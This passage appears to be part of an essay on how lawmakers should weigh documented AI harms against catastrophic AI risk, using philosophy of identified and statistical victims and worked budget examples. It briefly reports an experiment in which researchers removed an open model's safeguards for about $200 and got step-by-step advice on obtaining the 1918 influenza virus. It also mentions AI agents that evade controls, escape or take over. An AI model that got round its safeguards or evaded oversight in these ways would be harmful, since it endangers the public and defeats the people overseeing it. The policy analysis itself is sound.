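Finally, people whom AI has already injured have a claim to redress. If the police arrest a man because of a faulty face match, they have wronged him and somebody owes him compensation. But a prevention programme can't undo his arrest, and the people it will help can't be identified yet. His claim is therefore a strong reason to fund courts and legal aid, but a much weaker reason to spend money on preventing wrongful arrests rather than catastrophe.

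### Identified and statistical victims

People give more to save one identifiable person than to save a larger number of people they can't identify. After a child named Jessica McClure fell into a Texas well in 1987, people sent her family $700,000, according to *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012). The economist Thomas Schelling described the pattern in 1968. He imagined many people mailing small donations to prolong a six-year-old girl's life, while hardly anyone would pay to keep hospitals from deteriorating and causing a few more deaths.

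Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, defines an identified person as someone the decision-maker can pick out before deciding. Other people become identifiable only afterwards. For a statistical person, in the strict sense, there is no fact about who that person is. After officials vaccinate a whole population, for example, there may be no fact about who would have died without the vaccine. Most people who benefit from AI safety rules are probably statistical in this sense. If a rule makes self-driving cars safer, nobody will ever know whom it saved.

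Officials fighting AIDS in Africa have faced the question of whether to favour identified people. Some writers argued that prevention would save more lives than treating people already ill. The philosopher Johann Frick replied that there is a moral reason to favour the sick because they are identified. In his view, officials must be able to justify a policy to each person, given what the officials know in advance, and a sick person facing near-certain death has a stronger complaint than a healthy person facing a small risk of infection. Frick accepts that other reasons, such as the number of lives at stake, can outweigh this one.

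Żuradzki objects that Frick's view makes people's claims depend on what officials have chosen to find out. In his example, one vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second heals children completely, except for about 1,000 in every million who carry a rare gene and will die. On Frick's view, officials should use the first vaccine if a cheap test could identify the carriers, and the second if the test is very expensive. Yet the same children would die if officials chose the second vaccine, whatever the test cost.

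The philosopher Norman Daniels defends giving priority to identified victims on different grounds, arguing that it is unfair to leave all the risk on one person. Żuradzki shows that this argument can favour unidentified people instead. Suppose five men will die unless officials act, and the officials can save either Anthony or one of the other four, chosen at random. Sharing the chance of survival among four people is fairer by Daniels's standard than giving all of it to Anthony.

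*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) discusses a choice much like the one lawmakers face over AI. There is a one in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, and 100 Texans face certain death. A rescuer can remove the danger to only one group. Protecting New York saves 800 lives on average, so anyone who adds up expected deaths will choose it. But many philosophers reject simple addition, because it implies that preventing enough headaches is better than saving a life. They count a smaller harm only if it is serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake. They must then decide whether a one in 10,000 risk of death is serious enough to compete with certain death.

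Francis rejects the two standard answers, both of which favour the Texans. One is based on the risk each person faces in advance. If a lottery were going to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, each would face a risk of only one in 10,000. On this view, a rescuer should therefore save a single Californian from certain death and let the 800 die. Francis finds that conclusion plainly false.

The other standard answer treats the near-certain death of somebody as if the victim were already known. Francis objects with an example in which 99 million people each hold one of 100 million numbered tickets, and a draw will kill whoever holds the winning one. A rescuer can either stop the draw or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. According to the standard answer, she must stop the draw because somebody will almost certainly die. But if Bill alone had a ticket, she could let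 the draw go ahead and prevent the broken fingers. Bill's risk is one in 100 million in both cases, so Francis argues that his claim can't become stronger just because other people are in danger too. He concludes that small risks of death do compete with certain death, and that the rescuer should protect New York.

This removes one reason for neglecting catastrophe, that the risk to each person is too small to matter. But Francis stipulates the one in 10,000 chance as part of an example, whereas people disagree about the probability of catastrophe from AI.

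### Reasons to put catastrophe first

The scale of a catastrophe matters, but a lawmaker who compares expected deaths has already counted it. Supporters of prevention also stress that extinction is irreversible. Every death is irreversible, including one caused by a faulty car, but only extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake or rebuild. This argument is much weaker for a disaster that kills ten million people, because the survivors could change the law.

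Compensation would be impossible after extinction, and mostly impossible after a smaller catastrophe. At the American value of $14.2 million per life, ten million deaths would come to $142 trillion, which no company could pay. The threat of damages is therefore too weak a deterrent, and governments need rules that apply beforehand. But this argument is about which kind of law to use. It doesn't show how much of the budget should go to preventing catastrophes, since it applies equally to a start-up with no money whose product kills twenty people.

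Neglect can be a reason to spend more on a problem, because the first people to work on it can take the easy steps. But it isn't always a reason, since a problem may also be neglected because nobody knows what would help.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature has $50 million a year and is considering two programmes that would each cost the full amount. Programme A makes AI systems in hospitals safer and prevents 50 deaths a year. Programme B guards against an AI-related event that would kill ten million people, a catastrophe but not an existential one. Programme B cuts the annual chance of this event by 1 in 10,000, preventing 1,000 expected deaths a year, if the model behind it is right, and achieves nothing if the model is wrong.

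If *c* is the lawmaker's credence in the model, Programme B prevents 1,000*c* expected deaths. It equals Programme A when

1,000*c* = 50,

which means a credence of 5 per cent. If Programme B would also cause ten deaths a year whenever the model was wrong, perhaps by delaying useful medical software, she would need a credence of about 6 per cent.

The table shows which programme is better under three rules.

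| Credence in the model | Expected deaths B prevents | Every death counts equally | Deaths A prevents count triple | Ignore credences below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | A | A | A |
| 5% | 50 | Tie | A | A |
| 8% | 80 | B | A | A |
| 12% | 120 | B | A | B |
| 20% | 200 | B | B | B |

A lawmaker might give triple weight to the deaths that Programme A prevents because the patients are poor. Programme A then counts as preventing 150 ordinary deaths, and Programme B needs a credence of 15 per cent to match it. But the event would kill poor people too. If they made up a fifth of its victims and she also gave their deaths triple weight, the break-even credence would fall to about 11 per cent. If she thought that anyone who dies early is among the worst off, however rich, she would give every death in both programmes the same weight, and the figure would return to 5 per cent.

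Francis mentions another version of this idea, which gives priority to people with the worst prospects in advance. It could favour the 100 Texans, because they face certain death. It would do less for the patients Programme A would help, who are spread across many hospitals and each face a small risk.

Ignoring credences below 10 per cent has odd effects. At 9.9 per cent Programme B gets nothing, and at 10 per cent it gets the whole budget. The result also depends on how she divides up her beliefs. Suppose she gives a credence of 6 per cent to each of two rival accounts of how the event could happen, and Programme B would work equally well under either. Under the rule she must ignore both accounts, although she thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that one of them is right.

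If the threshold applied instead to the annual chance that the programme prevents the event, Buffon's figure of 1 in 10,000 would rule out Programme B unless she were completely certain of the model.

### What the next dollar buys

So far the example has assumed that the lawmaker must fund one whole programme or the other. In practice she can usually divide the money, and the first dollars tend to achieve more than the last. Suppose her credence is 10 per cent, so that Programme B as a whole prevents 100 expected deaths. Suppose also that each $10 million has the following effect.

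| Share of the budget | Deaths A prevents | Expected deaths B prevents |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 20 | 60 |
| Second | 13 | 25 |
| Third | 8 | 10 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 |
| Fifth | 4 | 1 |

Programme B is twice as good as Programme A overall, but the best division is $30 million for Programme B and $20 million for Programme A. This prevents 128 expected deaths, compared with 100 if Programme B received all the money. If her credence fell to 5 per cent, the two programmes would be equal overall, and she should reverse the amounts. That would prevent about 84 expected deaths, compared with 50 if either programme received all the money.

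Arguments about which danger is greater therefore don't settle where additional money should go. If the government had already spent $30 million on the catastrophe programme and nothing on the hospital one, someone who thought catastrophe the greater danger should still vote to give the next $10 million to the hospital programme. The same reasoning would favour the catastrophe programme if the hospital one had received the first $30 million.

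However, the first dollars spent on a problem are not always the most useful. A testing team of two may achieve nothing while a team of thirty finds dangerous faults, so a government that spreads its money too thinly can waste it. Legislative time is even harder to divide, because an unfinished bill has no effect.

### Measures that serve both aims

Lawmakers can partly avoid choosing between speculative and documented harms by adopting measures that help with both. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh call it a mistake to regard the two sets of concerns as disconnected. An auditor with access to a company's model can test whether it treats women worse than men and whether it tries to evade its controls. The tests differ, but both require a right of access. A reporting duty can cover both wrongful arrests and escaped AI agents, provided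 legislators don't limit it to very large disasters. Whistleblower protection also helps with both, because it lets employees report that managers ignored a test result, whatever the test was about.

Liability is better suited to documented harms. Arbel and colleagues think lawsuits over such harms can expose malfunctioning systems before they do widespread damage. They also warn that courts will probably be overworked, that injuries will often be hard to trace to a wrongdoer, and that penalties may be too small. Liability can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, by making companies more careful about smaller accidents.

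Price argues that limited time and money are a reason to deal with both kinds of risk together, because too much specialisation is inefficient. This makes sense for inspection powers and incident databases, which a government needs to create only once. It is less convincing for expertise, since someone who understands employment discrimination may know nothing about viruses.

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose "systemic regulation", which covers AI as a technology, from design and training to release, as well as its uses in areas such as lending. One reason is that officials can't supervise every use of a general-purpose system. Another is that serious mistakes can happen during training. At OpenAI, a coding error once reversed the goal of a language model, so that it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down most heavily. The researchers were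 asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think a mistake like this should count as a major accident.

They suggest licensing both the development of new systems and their use in new contexts. A company might have to show that its system is accurate and non-discriminatory as well as safe. They conclude that society does not need to choose between addressing present and future harms, and that concern about each strengthens the case for regulating the other.

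A single licence could cover both, but licensing officials, rather than the legislature, would then have to decide how many hours to spend testing for bias and how many for loss of control. Licensing would also miss some documented harms. The software that wrongly flagged black defendants was not a powerful general-purpose model, and regulators need rules about courtrooms to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues accept that such rules are also necessary.

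People who disagree about extinction can still support the same law. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One of its examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, one legislator may support a bill restricting AI-generated disinformation because it could distort the next election, while another may support it out of fear that a public which can't tell what is true will make bad decisions about far more powerful AI. Stix and Maas also suggest agreements on military AI, on publishing research that people could misuse, and on tools that secretly shape citizens' opinions.

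Stix and Maas contrast two groups of scientists to show that unity helps. A public quarrel in 2003 arguably deprived nanotechnology researchers of a chance to influence policy, while scientists who agreed in opposing missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A few chosen cases are weak evidence that agreement leads to success. Their account of what can go wrong is more useful. The parties to an agreement may discover too late that they disagree about a new case, or may settle on one policy when further argument would have led them to a better one. They may also agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which nobody can enforce. Stix and Maas therefore want agreement on concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

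The campaign group AlgorithmWatch seems open to this kind of agreement. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but they want the debate to concentrate on accountability rather than artificial general intelligence. Someone who fears extinction could also support a law that holds companies accountable for what their systems do.

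### Whether curing ordinary failings would be enough

Some critics think that measures against ordinary carelessness and malice would deal with extinction as well, so governments need not spend much on studying it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. In outline, it runs:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human failings contribute to it.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
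3. There are already other good reasons to reduce them.
4. If so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Some developers neglect their training data, some users trust a system too much, and some regulators put their own interests first. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has blamed many of AI's risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

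Swoboda and colleagues first question the last step. Someone may have to study the disasters that failings could cause to know which failings matter most. California alleges that poor safeguards led to the Hugging Face break-in. If so, that was an ordinary failing, but OpenAI has to think about what a capable agent might try to do in order to design better safeguards.

They also doubt that human failings are always necessary for a disaster. Several researchers might each act sensibly but together produce a danger because nobody foresaw how their discoveries would combine. A defender of the argument can call this lack of coordination a human failing too. But if every disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce human frailty no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

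Finally, some failings may be impossible to fix. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Swoboda and colleagues see this as a reason to consider more drastic precautions, since humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence. But if experts are this unreliable, they may also choose the wrong precautions.

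The argument from human frailty is more persuasive as advice about where to spend the next dollar than as a reason to spend nothing on studying AI takeover. Better security and honest testing reduce documented harms even if no superintelligence ever exists, so a lawmaker who thinks a takeover is unlikely should probably fund these first. But the first few researchers who study takeover scenarios cost little and may show which safeguards are missing.

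### Where the aims conflict

Openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, are a difficult case. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked one of Meta's models for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but after the researchers spent about $200 removing its safeguards, the altered version gave step-by-step advice. Although instructions are not the hardest part of making such a weapon, as Arbel and colleagues note, a company can't take a model back once people have copied it.

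Restrictions on release would also reduce some present harms, since people have adapted open models to produce spam and malicious software, but they would make other problems worse. A researcher who suspects that an open model is biased can test it without the developer's permission, and small companies can build on it without depending on a large one. Arbel and colleagues suggest keeping smaller, vetted models open while regulators treat the release of powerful ones with caution. Someone would still have to decide how much independent scrutiny to give up for a given reduction in the risk of a plague.

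Monitoring conflicts with privacy, because a company has to examine its users' conversations to catch people who ask AI for help with a weapon. Suppose a company has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its software detects nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent users. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 11,000 for every attacker it detected. If the company reported them all to the police, the precaution would become a large documented harm. Several American states and cities have already banned some forms of AI surveillance. Lawmakers can avoid much of this conflict by requiring companies to monitor their own agents during testing, which need not involve reading anyone's private messages. Several of the 2026 break-ins began during testing.

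The conflict over a single enforcement budget is harder to avoid. A regulator with 20 investigators might receive complaints about biased software every day from identifiable people who have lawyers, but none about extinction, so documented harms may gradually take up all the staff. Or one alarming incident may lead ministers to move every investigator to catastrophic risk and leave the complaints unanswered. Reserving some investigators for each kind of work would prevent both outcomes, but it could keep people in jobs where they achieve less.

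To defend its division of staff, the regulator would have to publish the assumptions behind it, including its credence that the work on catastrophe will succeed, the extra weight it gives to the worst off, and any probability below which it ignores a danger. It should also state what it expects one more investigator to achieve on each side, and which rights it will not trade for safety. Suppose it assigned five of the 20 investigators to catastrophe and put its credence at 4 per cent. A critic could argue that the credence should be 1 per cent, or could accept 4 per cent but object that the regulator had given too little weight to people wrongly refused work. If the regulator published only the number of investigators, the critic would not know which argument to make.
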